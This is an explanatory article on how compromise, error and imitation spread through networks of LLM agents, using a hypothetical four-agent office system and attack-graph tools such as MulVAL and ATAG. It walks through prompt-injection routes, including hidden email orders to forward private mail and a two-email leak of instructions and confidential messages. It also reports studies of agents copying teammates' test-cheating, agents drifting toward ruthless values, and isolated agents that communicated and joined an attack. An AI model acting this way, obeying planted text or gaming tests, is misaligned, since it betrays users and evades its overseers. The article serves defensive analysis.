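# How Small Flaws Compound Across Networks of AI Agents

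## Networks of AI agents and what can travel through them

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each with a language model at its core, that work on a task by passing information to one another. Companies use such systems to search the web, write software and handle mail. When agents are connected, a weakness in one can affect others that were never directly exposed to the original problem. A hidden instruction in an email may pass from agent to agent until it reaches one that can run programs, and a wrong figure in a summary may end up in every later document. To estimate how far such problems spread, researchers borrow from epidemiology and from computer security and reliability engineering, which trace how one break-in or broken part brings down a larger system.

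All of these methods start from a picture of which agents can influence which others, and from a decision about what is spreading.

### How text becomes action

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools, memory and messages. Definitions vary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, uses a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) formally defines an agent as a language model, a set of tools and a memory, and a message as a sender, a receiver and some text.

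The software gives the model one long text containing the agent's standing instructions, the task, the recent history and whatever the tools last returned. The model replies with more text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as to open a particular file or send a particular message. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the long text and calls the model again. Several agents become one system when the output of one goes into the text given to another. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a system in which a lead agent analyses the user's request, works out a strategy and launches specialised sub-agents that search in parallel.

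This arrangement is vulnerable because the owner's orders and material from strangers arrive in the same stream of text. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, compares this with an older problem in databases, where an attacker could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers fixed that problem with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text to the database separately so that it is never run as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. The agency warns that this problem may never be fixed as completely as the one in databases.

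Prompt injection exploits this weak point by placing text in material an agent reads, which the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Security specialists call the injection direct when a user types the text into the system, and indirect when the text is in a web page, a document or a tool's output. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email from an unknown sender that contains hidden instructions for the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

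In a network of agents this weakness can spread, because the report that a deceived agent sends to another agent is also text. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, traces the problem to systems that trust communication between agents by default. Agents forward messages, summarise them and store them in shared memory, and each of these routine actions can carry an instruction further from the stranger who wrote it.

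### Four agents and their links

A hypothetical office system has four agents. The Reader receives mail from outside the company, and the Researcher reads the web. Both report to the Planner, which decides what needs doing and instructs the Coder. The Coder can run programs. It keeps notes on its work in a file, and the Reader reads that file.

In a graph of this system, each agent is a node. A directed link, drawn as an arrow, runs from one agent to another when the first agent's output can reach the second's input, either directly or through a shared file, memory or tool. The direction matters because the Researcher can influence the Planner, but the Planner sends nothing back. The pattern of links is called the topology, and an agent's degree is the number of links into it plus the number out of it.

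| Agent | Untrusted outside material | Links in | Links out | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Mail | From the Coder, through the notes file | To the Planner | 2 |
| Researcher | Web pages | None | To the Planner | 1 |
| Planner | None | From the Reader and the Researcher | To the Coder | 3 |
| Coder | None | From the Planner | To the Reader, through the notes file | 2 |

The arrows show where a problem might spread. One path runs from the Researcher to the Planner, then to the Coder, and then through the notes file to the Reader. No path leads from another agent to the Researcher, so only the web can affect it. The Reader, the Planner and the Coder form a loop, so a problem can return to the Reader after someone has fixed it there.

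A hub is an agent with far more links than most. The term hardly applies in a network of four agents, where the Planner has only one more link than two of its neighbours, but hubs matter in large populations. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents. In one uneven network of 10,000 agents, almost half had four or five links each, while 2.5% had between 36 and 100. The average of 8.64 links described neither group well. Two networks with the same number of agents can therefore behave quite differently. Passaro and colleagues conclude that assessing the safety of such a population requires a map of who interacts with whom.

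### Compromise, error and imitation

An agent is compromised when it is following an attacker's instructions. The attacker, who may be a person or another program, chose the text for a purpose and can try again with different wording. In the office system, an attacker who wants the Coder to run a harmful program can write to the Reader or plant a web page for the Researcher, and needs only one of the two to work. So it makes sense to list the routes and ask how likely each is to succeed. If the planted text also makes each agent pass on a copy, it spreads much like an infection, and models of simple contagion apply. In these models, one contact with one affected neighbour can be enough.

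Honest errors are mistakes that nobody intended, as when the Researcher misreads a price and the Planner budgets with it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that once corrupt information is in an agent's memory, the agent can act on a flawed premise long after the original source is gone. But an agent that receives an error may be able to check it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) records a case in which two agents with unrelated sums saved their answers under the same name, so the later answer replaced the earlier one. When one of the agents read the entry back, it found 77, noted that this was incorrect for its own problem and submitted its own answer, 52, so the other agent's figure spread no further.

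Agents find an error harder to resist when their neighbours agree on it. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent's chance of adopting a claim follows an S-shaped curve. This pattern is typical of complex contagion, in which an agent usually changes only after several neighbours agree. Such claims spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. A model that treats every contact as a separate chance of infection would not predict this.

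The office system also shows how agreement between agents can mislead. Suppose the Researcher's wrong price passes to the Planner, then to the Coder, and then into the notes file, where the Reader finds it and repeats it in its next report. The Planner now has the same price from two agents and may think it has been confirmed, although both reports come from the same misreading.

In imitation, the third case, an agent does something its instructions forbid because another agent did it, without an attacker's order or a mistake of fact. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that included one faulty test, which an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions prohibited cheating. Agents in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted",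 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Some of the copying probably happened because every correct program failed the faulty test, while the record supplied code that passed it. But approval mattered too, since copying fell from 96% to 68% with the addition of one line about an audit that had reversed the approval.

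*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) found a much weaker influence in an experiment where agents had no teammate's cheat to copy. It ran 420 teams of three agents on coding tasks that no agent could complete honestly, and gave each member of a team a different task. A scripted fourth teammate then announced in the chat that it had cheated, announced that it had reported the broken test, or stayed silent. The agents cheated in 66.2% of cases after the confession, 62.9% with the silent teammate and 55.7% after the honest report. The high starting rate left less room for an increase than in Vaid's experiment, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, both would make sense if a working example spreads misconduct more than talk about it does. Vaid also tested talk alone, using a chat message in which the cheater endorsed the cheat. With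 the message, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without it.

Agents may also imitate one another more slowly. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents at a time play repeated games in which each could cooperate or exploit the others, and gave them personality questionnaires before and after. After play, DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed more often with statements of the "ends justify means" type, by 19 percentage points among neutral players and by 28 when one opponent had orders to be ruthless. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with them less often, by seven points in both settings. Chang and colleagues call the harmful drift "misalignment contagion". This is weaker evidence than Vaid's count of agents that broke a rule, because a questionnaire records a model's answers about itself.

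A model of imitation has to account for differences in how agents respond to what they see. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat, while gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96% once it saw a single accepted cheat. An average rate of spread for a team that mixed the two would describe neither agent. The model also has to account for agents that misbehave without a neighbour to copy.

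### Links that a diagram leaves out

Designers usually draw the messages between agents, but *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists other channels through which contamination can pass: shared memory stores, data that agents hand to tools, and files that several agents use. Message logs do not reveal all of these channels. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) defines a communication graph whose edges record which endpoints interacted, when, how often and in what volume. Someone who built such a graph from the messages in the office system would find three links but miss the fourth, between the Coder and the Reader, because those two never write to each other. They would wrongly conclude that a problem in the Coder stops there, when the Coder can affect the Reader and, through the Reader, the Planner.

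*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) proposes a notation with one style of line for communication and another for coordination through a change in the environment, so a diagram can at least include a notes file. It is harder to determine whether a possible channel acts as a link in practice. Abrahamsson and colleagues tested this directly. They gave each of four agents a short arithmetic task and a store for named values, which the instructions presented as a convenience for the agent's own work. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one calculation, so neither could finish without the other's result. No prompt mentioned other agents.

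When all four agents actually shared the store, both partners reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second version that another researcher built from a written protocol. When each agent had a private store behind the same interface, both partners reached the right answer in none of the 50 runs in either version. The shared store was therefore the link, though nobody had announced it. The team then removed the clause "check your workspace again before submitting" from the instructions. For the model gpt-6-astra, runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. All its agents looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, and without the reminder they did not look again after a partner had written something. The permissions had not changed, so an engineer who drew the graph from permissions alone would have drawn the same link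 in both cases.

People can also form part of a link between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) considers personal assistants that have private memories and cannot contact each other. Their users exchange documents and ask their assistants to read or write them. The study represents this as a graph whose nodes are agents and files. A report leads to the first person's assistant, which writes a handover document that the second person's assistant reads. The order of events matters because the document can carry only what the first assistant wrote before the second opened it.

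Two agents can be less separate than their names suggest. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) examined a system in which a single call to a language model chose the actions of two robots. When only one robot's observations contained hostile text, the other robot also misbehaved in 60% of runs, though there were only five runs per condition. Using a separate call for each robot stopped this transfer, but each robot remained vulnerable to hostile text in its own observations. A diagram of messages between the robots would not have shown that they shared a call. Text can also carry over between tasks within one agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that the agents it covered had no deliberate isolation between tasks, and that their tools all added results to the same running text. If a Reader built this way handled two emails in one session, it could carry words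 from the first into its report on the second.

Shared credentials also create links between agents. If the Researcher had the same file-storage login as the Coder, a compromised Researcher could write to the notes file and so reach the Reader directly, even though the diagram shows no arrow between them.

Drawing on an independent investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated began communicating with each other, and about 700 of some 1,200 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The real network had links that the design did not show.

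A graph that includes every conceivable influence also gives no help in deciding what to protect, because it connects every agent to every other. A reasonable rule is to draw a link wherever one agent's output can reach another's input under the permissions in force, and to estimate separately how often it does. A security analyst who is unsure about a link has reason to include it, because an attacker needs only one missed link. The case for including doubtful links is less clear when studying accidental errors, since a crowded graph can make them seem to spread more easily than they do.

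### Failing together without contact

Agents can go wrong at the same time without anything passing between them, because agents on the same model tend to respond alike to the same situation. This is one form of what reliability engineers call common-cause failure. In the first round of one of Vaid's team experiments, 133 of 408 agents cheated, although the shared record was still empty and no agent had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a single sentence telling the teams that any code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents worked alone and received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when agents worked in teams with an empty record and without the sentence.

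Deleting the sentence would have prevented most of the 133 first-round cases, whereas cutting links between those agents would have changed nothing. Someone who saw only the total might take it for an outbreak, look for the agent that started it, and choose the wrong remedy. To tell whether cases spread between agents or came from the sentence, an investigator needs a comparison group with no contact, such as Vaid's lone agents.

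The choice of model can matter more than any link between agents. Ozer and colleagues report that in their earlier work on impossible coding tasks, two models never cheated and one cheated every time. In a team built entirely on the model that always cheated, every agent would cheat even if they never communicated. An analyst can show this in the graph by drawing the shared model as its own node, with an arrow to every agent that runs on it, and can do the same for shared instructions. If all four agents in the office system ran on one model, that node would have four links out, more than any of the agents.

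### Five boundaries

Jing and colleagues sort the research on agent security by five boundaries and assign each attack to the boundary it breaks first. This provides a way to check a system for places where separation may fail.

| Boundary | What isolation should ensure | In the office system |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | A user's request does not override the rules of the system's operator | A job that an employee gives the Planner |
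| Agent and tool | Tools extend what an agent can do without steering its decisions | Results from the Researcher's search tool |
| Agent and execution | Something can still check or block a decision before it takes effect | The Coder's decision to run a program |
| Agent and agent | One agent's message stays a bounded contribution | Reports from the Reader and the Researcher |
| System and environment | Outside material stays an observation | Mail and web pages |

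Agents must cross boundaries to do any work, so a crossing is not in itself a fault. Jing and colleagues attach a contract to each interface that sets the trust, authority, capability and stored state a transfer across it may have. A transfer violates isolation only if it exceeds that contract. The Planner may give the Coder orders because the contract for that interface includes the authority to do so. The Reader may tell the Planner what an email contains, but if a sentence in the Reader's report works as an order, the report exceeds its contract, even if every word is copied accurately from the email.

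The survey acknowledges that assigning a failure to a boundary still takes judgement. The notes file could belong to the boundary between agents, because the Coder writes it and the Reader reads it, or to the boundary with the environment, where the survey places documents and memory entries. Work on isolation between agents is also less systematic than testing for attacks through users and outside material, which is fairly mature.

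The scheme works better against compromised agents than against mistakes. If the Researcher reports a wrong price, the error can pass to the Planner and then to the Coder without violating any contract, because reporting prices is the Researcher's job. Strict isolation would not catch the error, so someone would have to check whether the price was right.

The scheme describes an attack as a sequence of steps. A stranger's email contains a hidden order, and the Reader adopts it. This is a failure at the boundary with the environment, and Jing and colleagues would call it the primary violation because it comes first. The Reader's report then passes the order to the Planner, across the boundary between agents. The Planner, now acting on the stranger's behalf, instructs the Coder, and the Coder runs the program. Every step after the first counts as propagation. A mail filter that caught the hidden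 order would have stopped this sequence at the start, but it would not have stopped the same order on a web page, which reaches the Planner through the Researcher.

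## Attack graphs: finding every route to a compromise

An analyst can easily see how an attacker might get in from a diagram of four agents, but would probably miss some routes in a network with dozens of agents, shared files and known flaws. Security engineers therefore use software to search for these routes.

The software uses facts and rules to produce an attack graph, which is a diagram of every sequence of steps an attacker could take to reach a goal. A route is one such sequence, from an entry point to the goal. In the office system, one route to the Coder starts with an email to the Reader, and another starts with a web page that the Researcher opens.

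### State graphs and attribute graphs

In a state graph, each node describes the whole system at one moment. Suppose an analyst records only whether each of the four office agents is compromised. The graph then has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 nodes, one for each possible combination. An arrow leads from one node to another when the attacker can move the system from the first combination to the second in one step.

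In an attribute graph, each node stands for a single condition, such as "the Planner is compromised", and arrows lead from conditions to whatever they make possible. A graph of the same four agents needs only four such nodes.

For n yes-or-no conditions, a state graph can have up to 2ⁿ nodes, while an attribute graph has n. With 20 conditions, that is up to 1,048,576 nodes compared with 20. State graphs are also repetitive. An attacker who can take over three agents independently can do so in six orders, and a state graph has a separate path for each order.

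In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) ran an earlier state-based tool on a network of 10 computers with five flaws each. The tool took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges. Their tool, which builds attribute graphs, handled 1,000 fully connected computers on a desktop PC. Its graphs grow at most with the square of the number of computers, because each of its rules relates at most two computers.

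An attribute graph needs two kinds of connection. The Planner can become compromised through either the Reader or the Researcher. The Reader can become compromised only if hostile mail arrives, no check removes it, and the model follows the instructions in it. Ou, Boyer and McQueen use "or" nodes for conditions that an attacker can reach in different ways, and "and" nodes for steps that need all their conditions.

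A small graph can still contain an enormous number of routes. If an attack has ten stages and the attacker can choose between two agents at each, the graph needs only 20 nodes but contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. An attribute graph stays small because it does not list each route separately. When the same researchers tried to list every route through a real network of 20 machines, the number again became huge.

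### MulVAL

The 2006 work builds on MulVAL, a tool that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) designed to work out how flaws on different computers combine. MulVAL consists of facts, rules and an engine that derives everything that follows from them.

A fact is a statement about the system, such as "the web server has this known flaw" or "the web server may contact the file server". Scanning software supplies many of the facts automatically. A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, this follows". In Datalog, the logic language that MulVAL uses, it looks like this:

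L₀ :- L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ

The conclusion L₀ is true whenever conditions L₁ to Lₙ are all true. Under one rule, an attacker can run programs on a computer if they can reach a program there over the network and that program has a remotely exploitable flaw that gives them its privileges. Under another, an attacker who can run programs on one computer can reach any computer that the first is allowed to contact.

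The engine applies the rules to the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. In one of the 2005 examples, the attacker breaks into a web server, uses it to reach a file server, and alters the programs stored there. When someone at a workstation runs one of those programs, the attacker gains control of the workstation and can read a confidential project plan. Checking each computer separately would not reveal that a flaw in the web server endangers a document on the workstation.

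The method can also show which flaws matter less. On a real network with about 700 users, MulVAL found four known flaws on the workstations, but only one let an outsider in. The other three required an account on the machine, and only trusted people had accounts. The administrators patched the one flaw and avoided restarting machines that people were using. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the outside components used in software.

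Rules can form loops, just as the Reader, the Planner and the Coder do. MulVAL's engine avoids looping forever by storing each conclusion and not deriving it again. But an analyst cannot simply delete the arrow that closes the loop. The arrow from the Coder to the Reader adds nothing to an attack that arrives by email, because the Reader is already compromised, but it is the only way for an attack from the web to reach the Reader.

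### ATAG: the same method for agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) uses four modules to extend MulVAL to systems of agents. The Agent Modeler turns a description of the application into facts about agents and links. The Vulnerability Mapper looks up each agent's language model in a database and adds facts about the model's known flaws. The Attack Graph Generator runs MulVAL on these facts and new rules about agents. The Attack Graph Analyzer then lists the routes and gives each a risk score.

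ATAG has nine types of fact, some of them almost unchanged from MulVAL. For example, the type that meant "this computer may contact that one" in MulVAL means "this agent passes its output to that one" in ATAG.

| What the fact records | Example in the office system |
|---|---|
| An agent takes input from the user | The Planner receives a job from an employee |
| An agent produces the final text or action | The Coder runs a program |
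| An agent has a certain tool | The Coder has a tool for running programs |
| One agent passes information directly to another | The Reader reports to the Planner |
| Two agents exchange information indirectly | The Coder writes the notes file and the Reader reads it |
| An agent exchanges data with an outside service | The Researcher reads the web |
| An agent runs on a certain model | All four agents run on the same model |
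| A model has a known flaw | The model tends to obey instructions in documents |
| An agent lacks a certain guardrail, meaning a check on what goes in or comes out | The Reader has no filter on incoming text |

Public catalogues list known flaws in ordinary software under standard numbers. Gandhi and colleagues found no equivalent for language models, so they started one. When they published, it had 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and from attacks they carried out themselves. Each record lists an attack procedure, a model version and details such as the type of harm, the severity and, where known, how often the attack succeeded. One covers an attack that uses a poisoned document against a version of Llama 3 to extract private information, with a success rate of 64%.

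### How three rules reach a misleading itinerary

The first test application is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. City Selection reads the traveller's request and picks out the destination, dates and interests. Travel Research searches the web and compiles a city guide. Itinerary Generation turns the guide into a plan for the trip.

In the attack, someone slips an instruction into the request that tells the system to favour a particular website. The website has hidden text recommending a place that the attacker has chosen, and the finished itinerary sends the traveller there. ATAG derives this outcome with three rules:

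1. City Selection is vulnerable to prompt injection because it takes the user's input, lacks an input check, and runs on a model with a known weakness to planted links.
2. Travel Research is vulnerable to "excessive agency", meaning that it can be led to act beyond its task. It receives the output of an agent that is vulnerable to prompt injection, it has access to the internet, and its model has a known weakness to malicious outside services.
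3. Itinerary Generation is vulnerable to misinformation because it writes the final output, receives the output of an agent that is vulnerable to excessive agency, and runs on a model with a known weakness to specially written content.

Each conclusion is a condition of the next rule, so a missing check in City Selection leads to a false recommendation from Itinerary Generation. The graph has 18 nodes: 12 facts, three uses of a rule and three conclusions.

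If the developers added an input check to City Selection, the first rule would no longer apply and the engine would find no route. That result would be too reassuring, because Travel Research might still come across the attacker's website in an ordinary search, even if nobody had tampered with the request. The three rules cannot represent an attack that starts with such a search.

### The email responder

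The second application answers email. An Orchestrator receives a request to deal with the day's mail and directs four agents: a Fetcher, a Categorizer, a Prioritizer and a Drafter, which sends the replies. The attacker needs only to send two emails. The first gets the Categorizer to include its own instructions in its output, and the Drafter mails them to the attacker. The attacker uses them to write the second email, which gets the Drafter to search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with extracts.

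Six rules connect these steps, but the resulting graph does not quite match the attack. The graph begins with a prompt injection in the Orchestrator, which ATAG lists as the agent that takes the user's input, yet the attacker never touched the user's request. Checking that request would remove every route from the graph, even though hostile mail would still arrive through the Fetcher.

The rule for leaking mail also requires that an attacker can first make the Drafter leak instructions. An attacker who guessed how the system worked could skip that step. If the developers stopped only the leak of instructions, the graph would show the mailbox as safe when it might not be.

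### What the two applications test

Gandhi and colleagues carried out both attacks and report that ATAG captured every route they demonstrated. But they wrote the rules to describe these attacks. The result confirms that facts and rules can express attacks on agents, which was not obvious beforehand. It is much weaker evidence that ATAG would find an attack its designers had not thought of.

The test also covers only two applications, with eight agents between them, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The team leaves larger systems to future work.

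Missing facts can hide a route just as missing rules can. The rules require a fact specifying which model the Categorizer runs on, but the published list of facts for the email responder omits it. An engine given only that list could not derive the steps that go through the Categorizer. The published graph includes those steps, so the fact is probably missing only from the printed list, but in practice an omission like this would remove real routes without warning.

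Later work reduces this risk by collecting the facts automatically. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extracts them from source code written with any of five common frameworks, identifying agents, tools, memory and approval checks. It also detects the indirect link that forms when one agent writes to a store and another reads it. In a sample of 60 projects, it found a median of 28 links per project, compared with two for one existing tool and none for another.

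Wang and colleagues then ran the program on 5,399 projects. In 238 of them, text from a prompt could reach a sensitive tool, such as one that sends messages to outsiders or runs commands. Some of these routes may never occur in practice, because the program includes every step the code permits. Source code does not show whether a model will use a tool.

### Attacks that nobody has written down

Even with complete facts, MulVAL finds only attacks that follow from its rules. An attack that nobody has described will be missing from the graph, so an empty graph may mean only that the rules are incomplete.

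This is a bigger problem for ATAG than it was for the original tool. In 2005, Ou and colleagues wrote rules about general methods, such as exploiting a flaw in a program that listens to the network. New flaws could be added as facts, and the rules seldom had to change. ATAG's rules name particular attack procedures, so someone who discovers a new procedure has to write a new rule or classify the procedure under an existing name.

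An analyst can partly get around this by assuming undiscovered flaws. MulVAL can add one to any program and check whether the network would still be safe. In a simulated network of 1,000 computers with 20 kinds of program, it took 12 seconds to test each flaw alone and 273 seconds to test every pair. For agents, an analyst could assume that anything that reads outside text can be taken over. This would cover unknown flaws of a familiar kind, but not kinds of steps missing from the rules, such as an agent copying a teammate's cheat from a shared record.

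Other researchers have begun to automate rule writing. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026), language models draft the rules and MulVAL still does the reasoning. *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) turns written attack reports into rules by identifying what each step required and what it achieved. Both approaches should expand rule sets faster, although reports can only describe attacks that somebody has noticed.

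A broad survey of attacks can help an analyst see what a set of rules leaves out. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They traced each attack from the attacker's starting position, through the interactions it used, to the failure it caused, and found eight recurring paths. The office examples here are hypothetical.

| Path | What happens | Possible case in the office system |
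|---|---|---|
| Admission and composition | Inputs that look acceptable separately become harmful in combination | An email and a web page each hold half of an instruction, and the Planner joins them |
| Propagation and persistence | Hostile influence spreads between agents or survives in stored data | The Coder saves a planted instruction in the notes file |
| Routing and role manipulation | The attacker changes where messages go or what role an agent plays | Someone redirects the Reader's reports straight to the Coder |
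| Coordination and collective manipulation | Agents collude, or mislead a group that relies on their independence | The Reader and the Researcher, both compromised, report the same false price |
| Steering by peers or stored data | Interaction turns an agent away from its authorised goal | Repeated reports from the Reader draw the Planner away from its assigned project |
| Leakage between agents | Private information reaches someone who should not have it | The Coder puts a password in the notes file, and the Reader passes it on |
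| Delegation and authority | An instruction gains power as agents hand it on | A stranger's request becomes an order from the Planner to the Coder |
| Shared resources and control systems | One participant blocks the others or interferes with oversight | The Reader floods the Planner, and the Researcher's reports go unread |

An attack can combine several of these. For example, a stranger's order that reaches the Coder both spreads between agents and gains authority on the way. Yang and colleagues found many studies of propagation and collective manipulation, but few on steering or shared resources.

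ATAG's published rules cover planted instructions, agents led beyond their tasks, and leaks, but not collusion, redirected messages or exhausted resources. The method allows rules for these too, but someone would have to write them. A rule for collusion, for example, could require two compromised agents at once.

### Flaws that work only some of the time

ATAG's graph treats a flaw as either present or absent. This is reasonable for many software bugs, which the same input triggers reliably. But a language model may obey a planted instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. The poisoned-document attack on Llama 3 succeeded 64% of the time, yet the graph would represent an attack that succeeded 2% of the time in the same way and include the same route.

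This does little harm for some purposes. An attacker who can send thousands of emails may need only one to work, and a defender may want to know about every possible route. ATAG also accounts for success rates later, when it calculates risk scores. But in the graph alone, a route that depends on five unreliable steps looks as feasible as a route with one reliable step.

"Absent" is less trustworthy than "present" because a model with no record for a certain attack may resist it, or nobody may have added a test for it. The database had only 44 records for 37 model versions, an average of little more than one known attack per version.

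### When an attacker loses ground

MulVAL assumes that an attacker keeps any access already gained, so once the engine concludes that the attacker controls a computer, this stays true for the rest of the analysis. This assumption, called monotonicity, lets the engine ignore the order of events and helps keep the graph small. It suits ordinary networks fairly well, because breaking into one computer seldom makes an attacker lose control of another. Ou and colleagues argued in 2006 that even when an attacker does give something up along the way, the underlying cause is usually a faulty configuration, which a simple rule can still describe.

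An agent can stop being compromised without anyone repairing it. If the office software clears the Reader's running text after each email, it also clears any planted instruction. Suppose an attack works only if the Reader and the Researcher send the Planner matching false reports for the same decision. The attack fails if the software clears the Reader's text before the Reader reports, and the Researcher opens the hostile page an hour later. The graph would still contain the route, because it records that both agents can be compromised but not when.

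This assumption errs on the side of caution. If the facts and rules are right, it can add routes that would fail in practice, but it cannot hide one that would succeed. A team may therefore waste time closing routes that were never usable.

Clearing the text may also achieve less than it seems. In the email responder, the attacker kept the leaked instructions whatever happened to the Categorizer afterwards. An attack can also return through an agent's long-term memory. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a staged attack in which an agent mistook a harmful command for a user's preference and stored it. In a later session, the agent retrieved the command and deleted its own working folder.

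Li and colleagues reconstructed the whole sequence with a graph built from records of live runs. It connects what the agent read to what it stored, decided and did, so an investigator can trace an action back to its source or forward to its effects. They tested this on four staged attacks, one of which spread an altered task from one agent to another. Unlike ATAG's graph of possible attacks, this kind of graph covers what did happen. It also depends on good records, so if the software does not log what agents write to memory, the graph will be missing those links. Yang and colleagues add that a dependency graph does not prove that one event caused another, and they recommend replaying the run under controlled conditions or with a step removed.

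Another option is to go back to modelling states. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes agents and their tools as a system that moves from one state to another. This suits problems that depend on timing, such as a tool that behaves well until the user approves it and then changes. However, the number of states can grow very quickly, which is the problem attribute graphs were meant to avoid. Many combinations of tools can be analysed without modelling states. The paper gives the example of one tool that reads files and another that sends email, which are harmless separately but can leak data together. A single rule in an attribute graph could represent that.

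An analysis that assumes attackers never lose what they have gained also cannot represent repair, and research on real agents has a similar gap. Yang and colleagues found that researchers have studied recovery much less than how attacks spread. Removing the original source of an attack does not restore a system if copies remain in memories, files or login credentials, or in new agents that a compromised agent started. To recover fully, engineers would have to find all of these copies, withdraw any inherited permissions, repair the stored data and confirm that the system is safe again.

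## The probability that an attack succeeds

An attack graph shows which routes are possible but not how likely they are to work. To estimate that, an analyst gives each step the probability that it works once the attacker has everything the step requires. The word "compound", often used of such risks, covers two effects that work against each other.

Adding steps to a route makes it less likely to succeed, because every step has to work. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) gives the example of an attacker who must take over a web server, with probability 0.2, and then use it to attack a database, with probability 0.6. The chance of reaching the database is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The flaw in the database has a severity score of 8.5 out of 10, but it may add little risk to this network because the database is hard to reach.

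Adding routes makes an attack more likely to succeed, because the attacker needs only one to work. Suppose an attacker has 200 independent routes, each with a 1% chance of working. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one works is about 87%. A system can therefore be easy to break into even though every route looks safe on its own.

### Two routes to the Coder

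Both effects appear in the office system. The probabilities here are invented.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Hostile mail compromises the Reader | 0.3 |
| A hostile web page compromises the Researcher | 0.2 |
| A compromised Reader compromises the Planner | 0.5 |
| A compromised Researcher compromises the Planner | 0.5 |
| A compromised Planner compromises the Coder | 0.4 |

The mail route succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, and the web route with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04. If the two routes were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 1 − (0.94 × 0.96) = 0.0976.

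That is slightly too high, because it gives the attacker two separate chances at the step from the Planner to the Coder, which both routes share. The correct method first calculates the probability that the Planner is compromised. Mail compromises it with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the web does so with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (0.85 × 0.90) = 0.235. Multiplying by the probability of the last step gives 0.235 × 0.4 = 0.094.

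The error grows as more routes share a step. If ten agents like the Reader all reported to the Planner, the chance of compromising the Coder would be about 0.32. Treating the ten routes as independent would give 0.46, which is impossible because the last step succeeds only 40% of the time.

*A Sound and Practical Approach to Quantifying Security Risk in Enterprise Networks*, by Homer, Ou and Schmidt, turns this into a general method. The method calculates the result separately for each possible state of the shared conditions, then weights each result by the probability of that state. It also excludes any route that loops back to something the attacker already has. In the office, an attack that goes from the Planner to the Coder, through the notes file to the Reader and back to the Planner adds nothing to the Planner's 0.235. But if the notes file passes on a compromise half the time, a web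 attack reaches the Reader by this route with probability 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, which raises the Reader's total from 0.3 to 0.314.

With language models, it is not always clear whether a shared step is a single event. The figure of 0.094 assumes that the Coder obeys either all hostile orders from a compromised Planner or none of them. If the two attacks produced separate orders and the Coder responded to each independently, the correct figure would be 0.0976.

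### Scores that keep only the best route

ATAG, Gandhi and colleagues' attack-graph tool for agents, also scores the routes it finds. It multiplies the scores of all the conditions a step requires, using an attack's recorded success rate as the score of a known flaw. Each rule can also have its own score. Where several routes lead to the same condition, ATAG keeps only the highest score. With the office numbers, the Planner would score 0.15 and the Coder 0.06.

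The web route does not affect the Coder's score. If the company removed the Researcher, the score would stay at 0.06, although the real chance of compromise would fall from 0.094 to 0.06. With 200 independent routes, each with a 0.01 chance of success, the score would be 0.01, but the real chance of compromise would be 0.87.

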